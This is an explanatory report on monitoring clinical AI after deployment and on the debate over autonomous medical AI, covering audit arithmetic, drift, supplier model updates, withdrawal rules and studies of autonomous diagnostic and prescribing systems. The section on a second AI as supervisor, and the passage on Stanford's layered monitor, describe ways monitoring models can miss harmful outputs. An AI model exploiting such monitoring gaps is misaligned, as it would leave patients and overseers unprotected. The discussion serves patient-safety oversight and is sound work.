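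A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm in ordinary care, but *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that most clinical AI is invisible to them. When software renews a prescription, the hospital can tell the patient and give them a number to call.

### Who should watch

Joyce and colleagues recommend that every tool have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, even if the hospital bought the tool from a vendor. A separate governance team would oversee the owners and, if possible, include none of them. The people who introduced a tool may be too ready to dismiss a month of poor results as chance.

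Hospitals and manufacturers disagree about how to divide the work of monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier FDA consultation, patients asked for stronger reporting while device companies opposed new requirements. The American Hospital Association wants monitoring that does not consume too many resources. It warns that extending the requirements to low-risk tools could draw attention away from riskier ones, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

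Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can monitor a tool alone. The manufacturer can compare hundreds of sites and knows when its software changed, but it may never learn that a patient collapsed a week after a prescription renewal. The hospital may learn of the collapse without knowing that the manufacturer rewrote the software's instructions the day before. A contract can require each to share what it knows with the other.

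### What a 10 percent audit can find

Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and auditors read a random tenth of all cases, which is about the share audited at the end of some of Utah's pilots. The auditors will find, on average, one dangerous error for every 10,000 cases the software handles. The chance that they have found none after *n* cases is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 cases. At 3,000 renewals a month, that takes ten months. By then the software will have made about 30 dangerous errors on average, and the auditors will have read about three.

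The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every dangerous error they read. If they recognise 60 percent, they need about 50,000 cases.

Auditors can find dangerous errors sooner if they sample risky cases more heavily. Suppose one prescription renewal in ten involves a missing blood test or a drug with a narrow safety margin, and these renewals contain 70 percent of the dangerous errors. The auditors still read 100 of every 1,000 renewals, but they take 80 from the risky tenth and 20 from the rest.

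| How auditors choose the cases | Share of dangerous errors they read | Cases needed for a 95% chance of reading one | Time at 3,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 30,000 | 10 months |
| By risk; the risky tenth contains 70% of dangerous errors | 57% | 5,300 | Under 2 months |
| By risk; the risky tenth contains 5% of dangerous errors | 6% | 49,000 | 16 months |

The last row shows what happens if the hospital is wrong about where the danger is. Auditors should choose the 20 cases from the rest of the patients at random so that they can detect such a mistake.

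Auditors who sample risky cases more heavily also have to correct their error rate for the uneven sampling. Suppose that in 10,000 cases they read 800 of the 1,000 risky ones and find 16 errors of any kind, then read 200 of the other 9,000 and find one. The raw rate is 17 in 1,000, or 1.7 percent. But at those rates there would be about 20 errors in all 1,000 risky cases and about 45 in the other 9,000. The better estimate is therefore 65 in 10,000, or 0.65 percent, though 45 of those 65 errors are extrapolated from a single case.

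Random audits work better for more common errors. If 2 percent of renewals are wrong, a monthly audit of 300 renewals should find about six errors. A hospital that investigates whenever it finds 12 or more will have a false alarm in about one month in 50. If the error rate doubles, the hospital has a little over a 50 percent chance of noticing in the first month, and nearly 80 percent within two.

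### Drift

A tool's performance can change even if nobody modifies the tool. A new kidney clinic might send the health system many patients for whom ordinary doses are unsafe. Doctors might adopt a new guideline while the software still follows the old one. Or a laboratory might rename its potassium test, and the software would no longer find the results.

Law (2025) reports the FDA's view that tests on past records and fixed benchmarks provide a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Lenz notes that existing quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again after a design change, but that the performance of generative AI can drift even when the design stays the same. RAPS reports that FDA advisers have suggested auditing data at individual hospitals to catch local differences.

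Checks on incoming data often give the earliest warning. If the share of patients with a potassium result drops from 80 to 30 percent overnight, the hospital can act that morning instead of waiting for someone to become ill.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many products send queries to a language model that another company runs. That company can update the model without the device maker or the hospital doing anything, and an update that improves most answers may still make some worse.

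Suppose a renewal tool decides 960 of 1,000 test cases correctly. An update corrects 30 of its errors but introduces 25 new ones, so it now decides 965 correctly. If several of the new errors involve patients with dangerous potassium levels, the update has made the tool less safe despite the higher score. Reviewers should therefore read the cases that the tool newly gets wrong. They should also run the old version twice, since a language model's answer to the same case can change from one run to the next.

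Covington reports that the FDA is asking which contracts and technical controls would help manufacturers detect a supplier's model updates. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version. The Innolitics author also proposed in 2024 that manufacturers repeat a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. A fixed version only delays the change, because suppliers eventually retire old models, so the hospital should ask for the retirement date when it signs the contract.

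The FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially describe their models and could commit to announcing updates. The agency acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to report changes.

### Re-testing and agreed plans for changes

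The FDA is considering periodic re-testing, in which a device repeats the benchmarks it passed before release and must meet the same thresholds. Re-testing can detect changes in the model but not in the patients, because the test cases stay the same. The test's correct answers can also go out of date when guidelines change, so clinicians need to review them before each round.

Device makers can agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out the expected changes and how the maker will test them, and the maker can then make them without a new submission. Covington notes that such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. For generative AI, the options under discussion range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change, according to Arnold & Porter.

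A hospital can write a similar plan into its contract. For the renewal software, the vendor might only have to log changes to the wording of patient messages. A new model version would have to pass the original tests and run silently for two weeks, and clinicians would then approve its first few hundred renewals. The hospital would have to decide separately whether to add a new drug. An unannounced update fits none of these categories, so the plan should return renewals to clinicians until the tests are complete.

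### Can monitoring replace evidence before release?

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if monitoring after release is stronger.

Innolitics, whose clients would save money under such a policy, argues that a study before release measures only one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and that its cost can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring, it argues, covers the version patients encounter and can find failures that nobody thought to test for. The arithmetic supports part of this argument. A trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, so most trials would miss it, however carefully they were run.

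The same arithmetic is also the best argument against the trade. Monitoring finds a harm only after it has happened to someone, and a random audit may miss dozens of dangerous errors before it finds one. Small hospitals with few technical staff would find the fewest errors. Once a product is earning money, the company also no longer has an incentive to hurry a study that might remove it from sale.

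Lenz points to similar earlier guidance from the FDA, which allowed data collected after a device's release to settle remaining questions about whether it is effective, but says the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

Uncertainty about how much a device helps is different from uncertainty about whether it injures people. Allowing sales on the promise of later data is reasonable for a tool whose likely errors are frequent enough to count, show up within days and are easy to reverse. It is a poor choice for software that starts clot-dissolving treatment, because one error can kill and a hospital may see too few cases to notice a pattern. In either case, the FDA would need a way to stop sales if the promised data never arrived.

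### A second AI as supervisor

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A second AI can read all 3,000 renewals every month, which few hospitals could pay clinicians to do.

A supervising model may also miss the same problems as the model it checks. Suppose the renewal software makes 50 errors, 20 of them because a test result is missing from the record. A supervisor that reads the same record will probably miss all 20. If it catches 80 percent of the other 30, it finds 24 of the 50 errors, or 48 percent. A different supplier's model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, but it would still miss those 20 unless it had another source of data, such as the laboratory's own system. As with AI graders, clinicians still need to recheck a random sample of the cases that the supervisor passed.

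### What health systems can do now

Joyce and colleagues, at Duke University's health policy institute and health system, published their account in March 2026. It draws on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators, so it shows what is feasible but not how many hospitals do it.

Many of the recommended measures need little new technology. A hospital can keep a searchable list of its AI tools and their owners, add a thumbs-down button for strange outputs, and require vendors to highlight updates that could affect safety. It can also set thresholds for action and write down how staff will work if a tool goes offline.

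Duke Health added an AI flag to the form that staff already use to report safety events. When someone ticks it, the tool's owners, a clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the governance team join the usual investigation. Dashboards track events by severity, tool and location. The flag helps only if the person reporting knows that AI was involved. AHRQ advises hospitals to train their risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or obscure its cause.

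Many hospitals can't yet do all this. Joyce and colleagues find no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinical AI is in use, and say that often no one is clearly responsible for a given tool. Even Bryan Health, which they present as an example of careful review before deployment, was still defining its criteria for monitoring tools afterwards.

Hospitals can make up for some of this by pooling data. The American College of Radiology already collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and reports back to each organisation. If ten health systems with the same renewal software combined their random audits, they would reach 30,000 cases in one month instead of ten. They would also have to share version histories, since averaging results across versions could hide a fault in one of them.

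### A withdrawal rule

Liu and Liu propose controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI's actions when the conditions that supported them fail. For renewals, withholding sends a single case to a clinician. Downgrading brings back approval before action, and suspending switches the software off. A hospital could set its triggers in advance:

| Trigger | Response | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
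| A required test result is missing | Withhold that renewal | The software, automatically |
| The software misses a hard stop | Downgrade every drug that relies on that check | The clinical owner |
| The monthly audit of 300 finds 12 or more errors | Downgrade the affected drugs, or all drugs if there is no pattern | The governance team |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Downgrade all renewals until re-testing is complete | The technology owner |
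| A patient suffers serious harm and the software may have contributed | Suspend | Any clinician or pharmacist |

It should be easier to stop the software than to restart it. A single pharmacist who suspects a serious fault on a Saturday night needs a number to call and the authority to have the software switched off. Restarting it should wait until the governance team has seen an explanation of the fault and new test results.

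Too many automatic triggers would make the rule unworkable. If a hospital tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, there will be at least one false alarm in about a third of months. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A few serious triggers can change the software's permissions immediately, while the others prompt someone to investigate.

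Going back to human approval also requires enough clinicians to do it. At five minutes a case, auditing 300 renewals takes 25 hours a month, while approving all 3,000 takes 250. A hospital that has moved those clinicians to other work can't immediately staff the additional 225 hours. Until it does, some patients will wait and others will get prescriptions that someone approved without reading.

A hospital has to arrange cover before it removes approval, for example by naming clinicians it can call back from less urgent work. It can expand the software's permission only as fast as its reserve of reviewers grows. Running a full day on the fallback every few months would show whether the plan works and let clinicians practice decisions they might otherwise lose the skill to make.

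Withdrawing permission doesn't help patients who already have the wrong drug. If a fault went unnoticed for three months, the software may have sent 9,000 renewals in that time. If a log records the software version and data used for each renewal, staff can find the patients at risk and phone those in most danger first.

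## Systems that already act alone, and the case for more of them

Regulators have already let a few tools give patients a result that no clinician has read. The best-known ones look for diabetic eye disease, report normal chest X-rays, and decide which skin lesions need a dermatologist. Each does one narrow task and passes doubtful cases to a person. People who want wider autonomy point to these tools and to newer systems that have outscored doctors in simulations of whole cases.

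### Tools that decide who needs a specialist

| Tool | What it decides alone | What goes to a clinician | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), for diabetic eye disease | That an adult with diabetes can wait 12 months for the next eye test | Positive results, and photographs that are still unreadable after another try | FDA authorisation since 2018 |
| ChestLink, for chest X-rays | That an X-ray shows nothing abnormal | Every X-ray that it cannot confidently call normal | European CE mark since 2022, in Class IIb |
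| DERM, for skin lesions | That a lesion is harmless and the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway | Suspicious lesions, poor images, and lesions outside its approved use, such as those under a nail | European CE mark since 2025, in Class III; conditional recommendation for England's NHS |

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices sight loss. With LumineticsCore, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes and the software gives the result. It is only for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with this eye damage, and people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision should see an eye specialist instead.

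Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, tested the software on 900 patients at ten clinics. Its sensitivity was 87.2 percent and its specificity 90.7 percent, both above targets set beforehand. It could read the photographs of 96 percent of patients. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a tool with these results would miss about 26 of them, and those patients would be told to come back in a year. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next test can catch many of these errors if the patients return.

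The best evidence for ChestLink comes from *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), a study of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software correctly identified 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8 percent of all the X-rays in the study. It also called 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays normal, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was 99.1 percent, but about one in 13 of the X-rays it would have reported without a radiologist showed some abnormality. The radiologists' own reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72 percent of the abnormal X-rays, partly because radiologists often leave out minor or long-standing findings. The software would save radiologists more work in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

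DERM works on close-up photographs that staff take through a magnifying lens. In May 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS in England on treatments and technology, recommended it for three years while the health service collects more evidence. The review behind that decision estimated a sensitivity of about 96 percent for skin cancer and a specificity of about 65 percent. At those rates, if 60 of 1,000 patients had skin cancer, DERM would send about 390 to a dermatologist and discharge about 610, two or three of whom would have cancer. There is much less evidence on how well it works on black or brown skin, and NICE asked for more.

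None of the three tools starts a treatment. The most dangerous thing each can do alone is clear someone who is ill, and the share of ill people it clears measures that danger fairly well. Each also relies on specialists who can see the patients it does not clear.

### UpDoc's insulin tool

UpDoc's software does change treatment. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 to help people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the protocol, and the software talks to the patient, collects glucose readings and applies the clinician's rules. The agency had been clearing simpler apps of this kind since 2016.

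Nayak, Vakili and colleagues tested an earlier voice assistant in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023). Two of the researchers founded UpDoc. They randomly assigned 32 adults to the assistant or to usual care for eight weeks. Half of those with the assistant reached their best insulin dose within 15 days, while the typical patient in usual care had not reached it after 56. By the end, 81 percent of the assistant group had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25 percent of the usual-care group. A trial of 32 people can detect a benefit this large but is far too small to estimate how often dangerously low blood sugar occurs.

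The clinician authorises a plan for a particular patient rather than each step. This is bounded autonomy. In the Utah pilots, by contrast, the software itself judges whether a renewal is suitable. If UpDoc's software gives a bad dose, an investigator can check whether the protocol was wrong or the software failed to follow it. If a language model chose the dose itself, there would be no such protocol to check against.

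### MIRA in simulated hospital records

The evidence for much broader autonomy comes mainly from simulations. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a copy of a hospital record system. MIRA questions a patient, orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis, and prescribes drugs, books surgery or arranges admission. A second language model plays the patient, using the history doctors wrote down at the time.

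The researchers ran MIRA on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. They also asked physicians in Germany to work through 311 of those cases in the same simulation, with the same results available.

| | Diagnosis correct | Share of the original blood tests requested |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% | 51.1% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% | 28.3% |
| Six physicians of mixed seniority | 71.1% | 34.6% |

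MIRA also followed treatment guidelines more often than the physicians did, but it requested far more blood tests. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), the researcher Wei Xing suggests that the extra information could itself explain the higher accuracy. Ordering more tests may also be a real advantage, since they were inexpensive and MIRA still requested only about half of those the hospital had run. The physicians had to request each test through an unfamiliar program, so they may have ordered fewer than they would at work.

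The choice of cases matters more. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, and Ferber and colleagues kept only those whom the emergency department had diagnosed correctly on admission, judging by the final diagnosis. The study therefore cannot show whether MIRA would catch the illnesses that emergency doctors miss, which is where a better diagnostician would help most. It also cannot show how often MIRA would find a disease in someone who has none of the eight.

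A board-certified physician checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid orders. Finding no such problems in 56 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about 5 percent. In a separate check of 468 prescriptions for 56 patients, 97.6 percent had the correct number for the dose. The 11 wrong doses could have affected as many as one patient in five. A pharmacist would catch some of these errors, but the simulation did not include one.

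MIRA's admission decisions were cautious. In 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lung, a modified version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. An emergency department might accept these extra admissions unless it was so busy that they could use up its beds.

Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start by using MIRA for narrow, high-volume jobs, such as listing the drugs a patient already takes, and to have physicians review the output. They do not propose to let it run an emergency department.

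### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and choose tests. Microsoft published a study of the system in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The researchers turned published cases into a step-by-step exercise in which the AI or physician starts with a short description and must ask for everything else. They used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints them because they are unusually difficult, and a second set of 325 patients whom an emergency department had admitted to hospital.

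The system's lead over the doctors depends heavily on which resources the doctors could use. The earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Those physicians were generalists, and according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The 2026 study also tested physicians who had reference materials. The table combines figures from The Stack and from *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

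| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | What the physicians could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 version | 85.5% | 19.9% | No references or colleagues |
| Journal cases, 2026 study | 83.2% | 22% | No references |
| Journal cases, 2026 study | 83.2% | 36.1% | Reference materials |
| Emergency admissions, 2026 study | 80.3% | 46.8% | Not comparable in difficulty with the journal cases |

Even the narrowest of these gaps is large, and better access to textbooks is unlikely to close it. But Microsoft didn't test specialists or teams, and a hospital would normally send a puzzling case to one or the other. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that the physicians worked individually.

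Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9 percent of the journal cases at an estimated $8,400 each. The panel arrangement added about four percentage points and cut that cost by about $3,000. It made no significant difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. It helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 46 percent to nearly 69 percent. A hospital could therefore get most of the diagnostic skill by buying a strong general-purpose model, without Microsoft's system, and newer models than those in the study are already on sale.

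Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed the recorded diagnosis in 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13, or 18 percent. If the other records had errors at a similar rate, the diagnoses used to score both sides of the comparison would be wrong for nearly one patient in five, and some answers counted as mistakes would have been right.

### What a simulation leaves out

MIRA questioned a simulated patient that answered from a history a doctor had already taken and put in order, so part of the hard work was done before MIRA began. Real patients leave things out, contradict themselves, or mention chest pain only as they are leaving.

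The tests have a similar problem, because an old record contains only the results of tests that someone ordered. If MAI-DxO requested a test that nobody had done, a language model could make up a plausible result. So the system never had to deal with a scan that would take six hours, a lost sample or a result that fitted no diagnosis.

Neither study followed a decision to its consequences. No patient got worse after a wrong antibiotic, and the system had no chance to notice when a patient failed to improve on the right one, although treatment often depends on such follow-up. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol considers the results of MIRA and a companion study of Google's conversational system AMIE preliminary for similar reasons.

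AMIE matched or beat 21 primary care physicians across 100 simulated series of visits. But Xing notes that in an earlier study with real patients, doctors produced more practical and less costly care plans than AMIE did, and that the newer paper does not address this. A system can lose part of its advantage when it is used with real patients, and measuring that loss requires a trial.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who consent will talk to the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. The hospital also supplied MIRA's cases and the emergency cases for MAI-DxO. Good results there would show that the system can cope with real patients, but other hospitals would still have to test it with their own.

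### The case for wider autonomy

Supporters of autonomy usually begin with the patients who get no care, or get it too late. The shortage of doctors is the main reason they give. Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors*, a post by a company that would benefit from the change, collects the figures that they tend to cite:

- One study estimated that a primary care doctor with 2,500 patients would need 27 hours a day to give them all the care that guidelines recommend. With a full team to share the work, the doctor would still need more than nine.
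- About 46 percent of US counties have no cardiologist. People there travel an average of 87 miles to see one and get home again.
- The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 doctors by 2036.

Such projections are uncertain, as the width of that last range shows, but even a shortage at the low end will not shrink quickly, because training a doctor takes a decade or more.

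High blood pressure is a good example for this argument. Doctors know how to treat it, and the drugs are cheap and effective, but PHTI reports that only one in four of the roughly 120 million Americans with the condition have it under control. Controlling it takes repeated measurements and small changes of dose, which software can do every week and a clinic may do twice a year.

The best direct evidence that an autonomous tool can reach more patients comes from retinal screening. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21, below the authorised age for LumineticsCore. Half had the AI eye test during their diabetes appointment, and the rest got a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had had an eye test, compared with 22 percent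 of the second. Among those whose AI result was abnormal, 64 percent went on to see a specialist, so about a third of the patients who needed one still did not. The trial did not measure whether the testing improved anyone's sight.

A second argument is that human review may add little safety for what health systems spend on it. In experiments, reviewers have missed many errors and sometimes changed correct answers. In Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*, Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine argues that reviewing every decision can add delay, particularly where AI already performs strongly, as in image analysis. She would keep clinicians involved where they improve results. This argument is much stronger for a task like retinal screening, which has been tested in a large trial, than for prescribing, where nobody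 yet knows how good the unreviewed decisions are.

Participants in PHTI's workshop also objected to judging AI against ideal care. Only about half of patients get the care that guidelines recommend. A patient's alternative to a well-tested therapy chatbot may be an unskilled therapist, a general-purpose chatbot or nothing. One participant warned that "setting unrealistic evidence bars risks denying care to the people who need it most."

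This reasoning gives reason to question the usual order of staged deployment. If the aim is to improve on the care people get now, the patients with the most to gain are often the sickest and the worst served, and a rollout that begins with healthy, well-insured people reaches them last. The workshop's participants disagreed about where to start. Some favoured low-risk patients, which would be safer because a tool's early mistakes would do less damage.

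### "Better than today"

The Medicare agency, CMS, has adopted a version of this comparison. Stephanie Carlton, its deputy administrator and chief clinical AI officer, said at the event covered by Fierce Healthcare that the agency wants to collect only enough data to ensure that AI does no harm and meets a "better-than-today standard for patients".

The standard is sensible, but it has to specify which patients' current care it means. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people have high blood pressure. 600 of them see a doctor regularly, and 60 percent of that group have their blood pressure under control. The other 400 have no regular care, and only 10 percent of them have it under control. Suppose an autonomous system would bring it under control for 50 percent of the people in either group.

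| Who uses the AI | Controlled among the 600 | Controlled among the 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (today) | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Everyone | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Only those without a doctor | 360 | 200 | 560 |

Giving everyone the AI improves the average result compared with today, but 60 fewer of the people who had a doctor have their blood pressure under control. An insurer that looked only at the total could approve the change, which would also save it money on doctors. PHTI's participants wanted the baseline to reflect the local population, which would reveal this loss if evaluators reported results separately for people who had a doctor and people who didn't.

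The care that an autonomous tool is compared against also changes. A clinic improves its care when it hires a nurse to adjust blood pressure tablets or gives its doctors a good assistive tool, so an autonomous tool that passed the comparison a year ago might fail it now.

### The Medicare agency's roadmap

The agency set out its plans on 13 November 2026 in a roadmap for what the administration calls clinical super intelligence. National Law Review describes it as aspirational and non-binding. The agency expects to begin with low-risk uses and writes that the technology will not replace the relationship between doctor and patient. Its ideas go well beyond today's assistive tools, however:

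- AI could conduct parts of the annual wellness visit that Medicare offers.
- Medicare could pay for AI-led management of chronic illness according to patients' results.
- Private insurers could offer AI-led plans to people in Medicare Advantage and the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces.
- One national standard could replace separate state rules, which might affect experiments such as Utah's.

ExecutiveGov reports that the agency also wants transparent performance reports, patient consent, and more data on how products perform after release. According to National Law Review, the emphasis on monitoring after release and the "better than today" standard suggest that the agency may support early adoption even where some risks remain.

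The roadmap cites MAI-DxO's score of 85.5 percent, against about 20 percent for practising physicians, to show what the technology can do. Those figures come from a 2025 comparison in which the physicians could not look anything up. Microsoft had published the fairer comparison three weeks before the roadmap came out. The newer figures still favour the AI, so the agency could have used them without weakening its case much.

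Officials are less sure about AI's effect on costs. Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency, warns that AI will "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). He thinks the later savings will be worth it. Carlton hopes that technology will have lowered costs sharply by December 2028, and points to ACCESS, the programme that pays for patients' outcomes, as the first test. The agency is already extending ACCESS to more chronic conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*), although the programme began only in July and can have produced few results so far.

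Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Future of Health Care*, write that guaranteed payment could make AI the first point of contact in some settings. Such payment would also force the government to decide who is liable for mistakes and who gets the money.

### ADVOCATE

ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, is funding the most direct attempt to build an autonomous clinician. Its ADVOCATE programme has $62.7 million over four years to develop an AI agent that cares for people with heart failure between visits, at any hour, and to get the FDA to authorise it. ARPA-H estimates that such an agent, which does not yet exist, would save $28 billion a year in heart failure care alone.

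Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, wants the agent to do essentially everything a clinician can do over the phone, according to TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*. In time this would include diagnosis, triage and prescribing new drugs. The agent would still bring in the clinical team when needed, so it would not be fully autonomous.

Three companies are building competing versions. Atman Health is combining a decision engine based on medical evidence with a voice interface. Tempus AI is extending a health app it already sells. UpDoc is keeping the two-part design of its insulin tool, in which one part talks to the patient and each proposed action must satisfy a separate set of rules written by clinicians. The companies have 24 months after being awarded their contracts to apply to the FDA.

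Stanford University is building a second AI to supervise the first. It will filter out unusual cases, screen the rest against fixed rules, and send the doubtful ones to a slower auditing agent that gives reasons for each judgement. This saves computing power because most outputs never reach the auditing agent, but a harmful decision that looks ordinary and breaks no rule may never reach it either.

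ADVOCATE includes much of the testing that the simulations lack. Kaiser Permanente plans silent running and then randomised trials among its own patients, and Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. The rural sites matter particularly because the programme's main justification is that half of counties have no cardiologist. An agent that works well at Kaiser, where a cardiologist can take over the same day, might be much less safe where the nearest one is an hour's drive away.

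### The wider push, and doubts inside government

The Department of Health and Human Services has made clinical AI a priority at three of its agencies (the Medicare agency, the FDA and ARPA-H). It published a department-wide strategy in December 2025 and asked the public how to speed up adoption. TechTarget reports that it received more than 7,300 comments, and that many commenters asked for better coordination and clearer ways to measure whether a tool is good enough. Another FDA programme, TEMPO, lets some digital devices reach patients before full clearance, according to Empirical Health.

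At the event covered by Fierce Healthcare, the FDA's Rick Abramson said the agency's evidence standard for generative AI will change because the present one is a "square peg and round hole". Companies are preparing for change too. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the smart ring maker Oura plans to buy an AI-based primary care company, and that one executive at an industry conference spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

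Some of the officials involved think the department is moving too fast. Jewett's *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* cites participants in the discussions who describe colleagues' worries that the evidence of safety and effectiveness is inadequate, and that Silicon Valley investors with little previous role in federal health policy now have too much influence over it. These are anonymous accounts of private discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how many officials share the concerns. But the concern about evidence has some basis, because results so far for the broadest systems the department hopes to deploy come mostly from simulations.

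## The case against fully autonomous systems, and the replies

Critics of autonomous AI raise two different objections. One is that autonomy is premature, because nobody has shown that these systems are safe enough. The other is that some decisions should stay with clinicians however good the AI becomes. A large trial with a good result should answer the first objection but not the second, so asking critics whether such a trial would change their minds helps show which objection they hold.

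### Who holds each view

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that autonomy is premature. They think it is dangerous to treat more autonomy as the natural next step once a model performs acceptably, and want autonomy to depend on accumulated evidence. The federal officials who privately worry about thin evidence seem to hold a similar view.

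*Beyond the Exam* objects to full autonomy in principle. It proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that must stay under human authority however capable the AI has proved to be.

The AMA's case rests partly on the current state of AI and partly on the nature of medicine. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop", which leaves room for change. But he also called medicine an art and doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising it, an objection that no trial result could answer.

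An article in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 made the case for autonomous systems. According to Owens, it argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. It predicts that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes its claim that AI alone is likely to do better on such tasks than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

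Both sides have money at stake, though their arguments still have to be judged on their merits. The AMA represents physicians. The investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health technology company Curai Health, co-wrote the *JAMA* paper.

### Untested situations, rare dangers and repeated flaws

Patients can tell a chatbot anything, in any words and any order. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations, and developers can test only a small fraction of them. A fully autonomous system will therefore encounter untested situations with no clinician there to notice.

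But nobody tests doctors on every possible patient either. Examiners use a sample, and a good random sample supports conclusions about the whole group it came from. Developers can also restrict what the software can do. If it can only renew a prescription at the same dose, a strange message from a patient can't make it double the dose.

This reply works well for bounded autonomy but less well for a fully autonomous system, which by definition has to handle the hard cases too. A sample of last year's patients is weak evidence of how the system will handle a new disease, a new drug or a kind of patient the hospital has never treated.

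Another argument is that software could make fewer errors than doctors and still do more harm, because a few dangerous errors can outweigh many minor ones, as in the earlier comparison of two reviewers.

This is a good objection to reporting only the average, but a separate count of dangerous errors might favour the AI. Few hospitals know how many such errors their own doctors make. Getting enough cases is harder. If doctors make four dangerous errors in 10,000 decisions, evaluators would need to see about 7,500 decisions by the software without a dangerous error to be reasonably confident that it makes them less often. They can learn faster by deliberately collecting dangerous cases, but only for dangers they already know about. Supporters of autonomy can therefore gather the evidence needed to answer the objection, at some expense.

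Critics also point out that different doctors make different mistakes, while every copy of a model has the same flaw. Imagine 1,000 doctors who each see ten patients a month taking two drugs that are dangerous together. If 5 percent of the doctors don't know about the danger, they expose 500 patients a month. If all 1,000 practices rely on software that fails to flag it, it exposes 10,000 in the first month.

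However, one correction can fix the software everywhere, while each of the 50 doctors has to learn about the danger. If the developer fixed the flaw after a month, the software would have exposed as many patients as the doctors do in 20 months. If nobody noticed it for two years, the software would have exposed 240,000 patients and the doctors 12,000.

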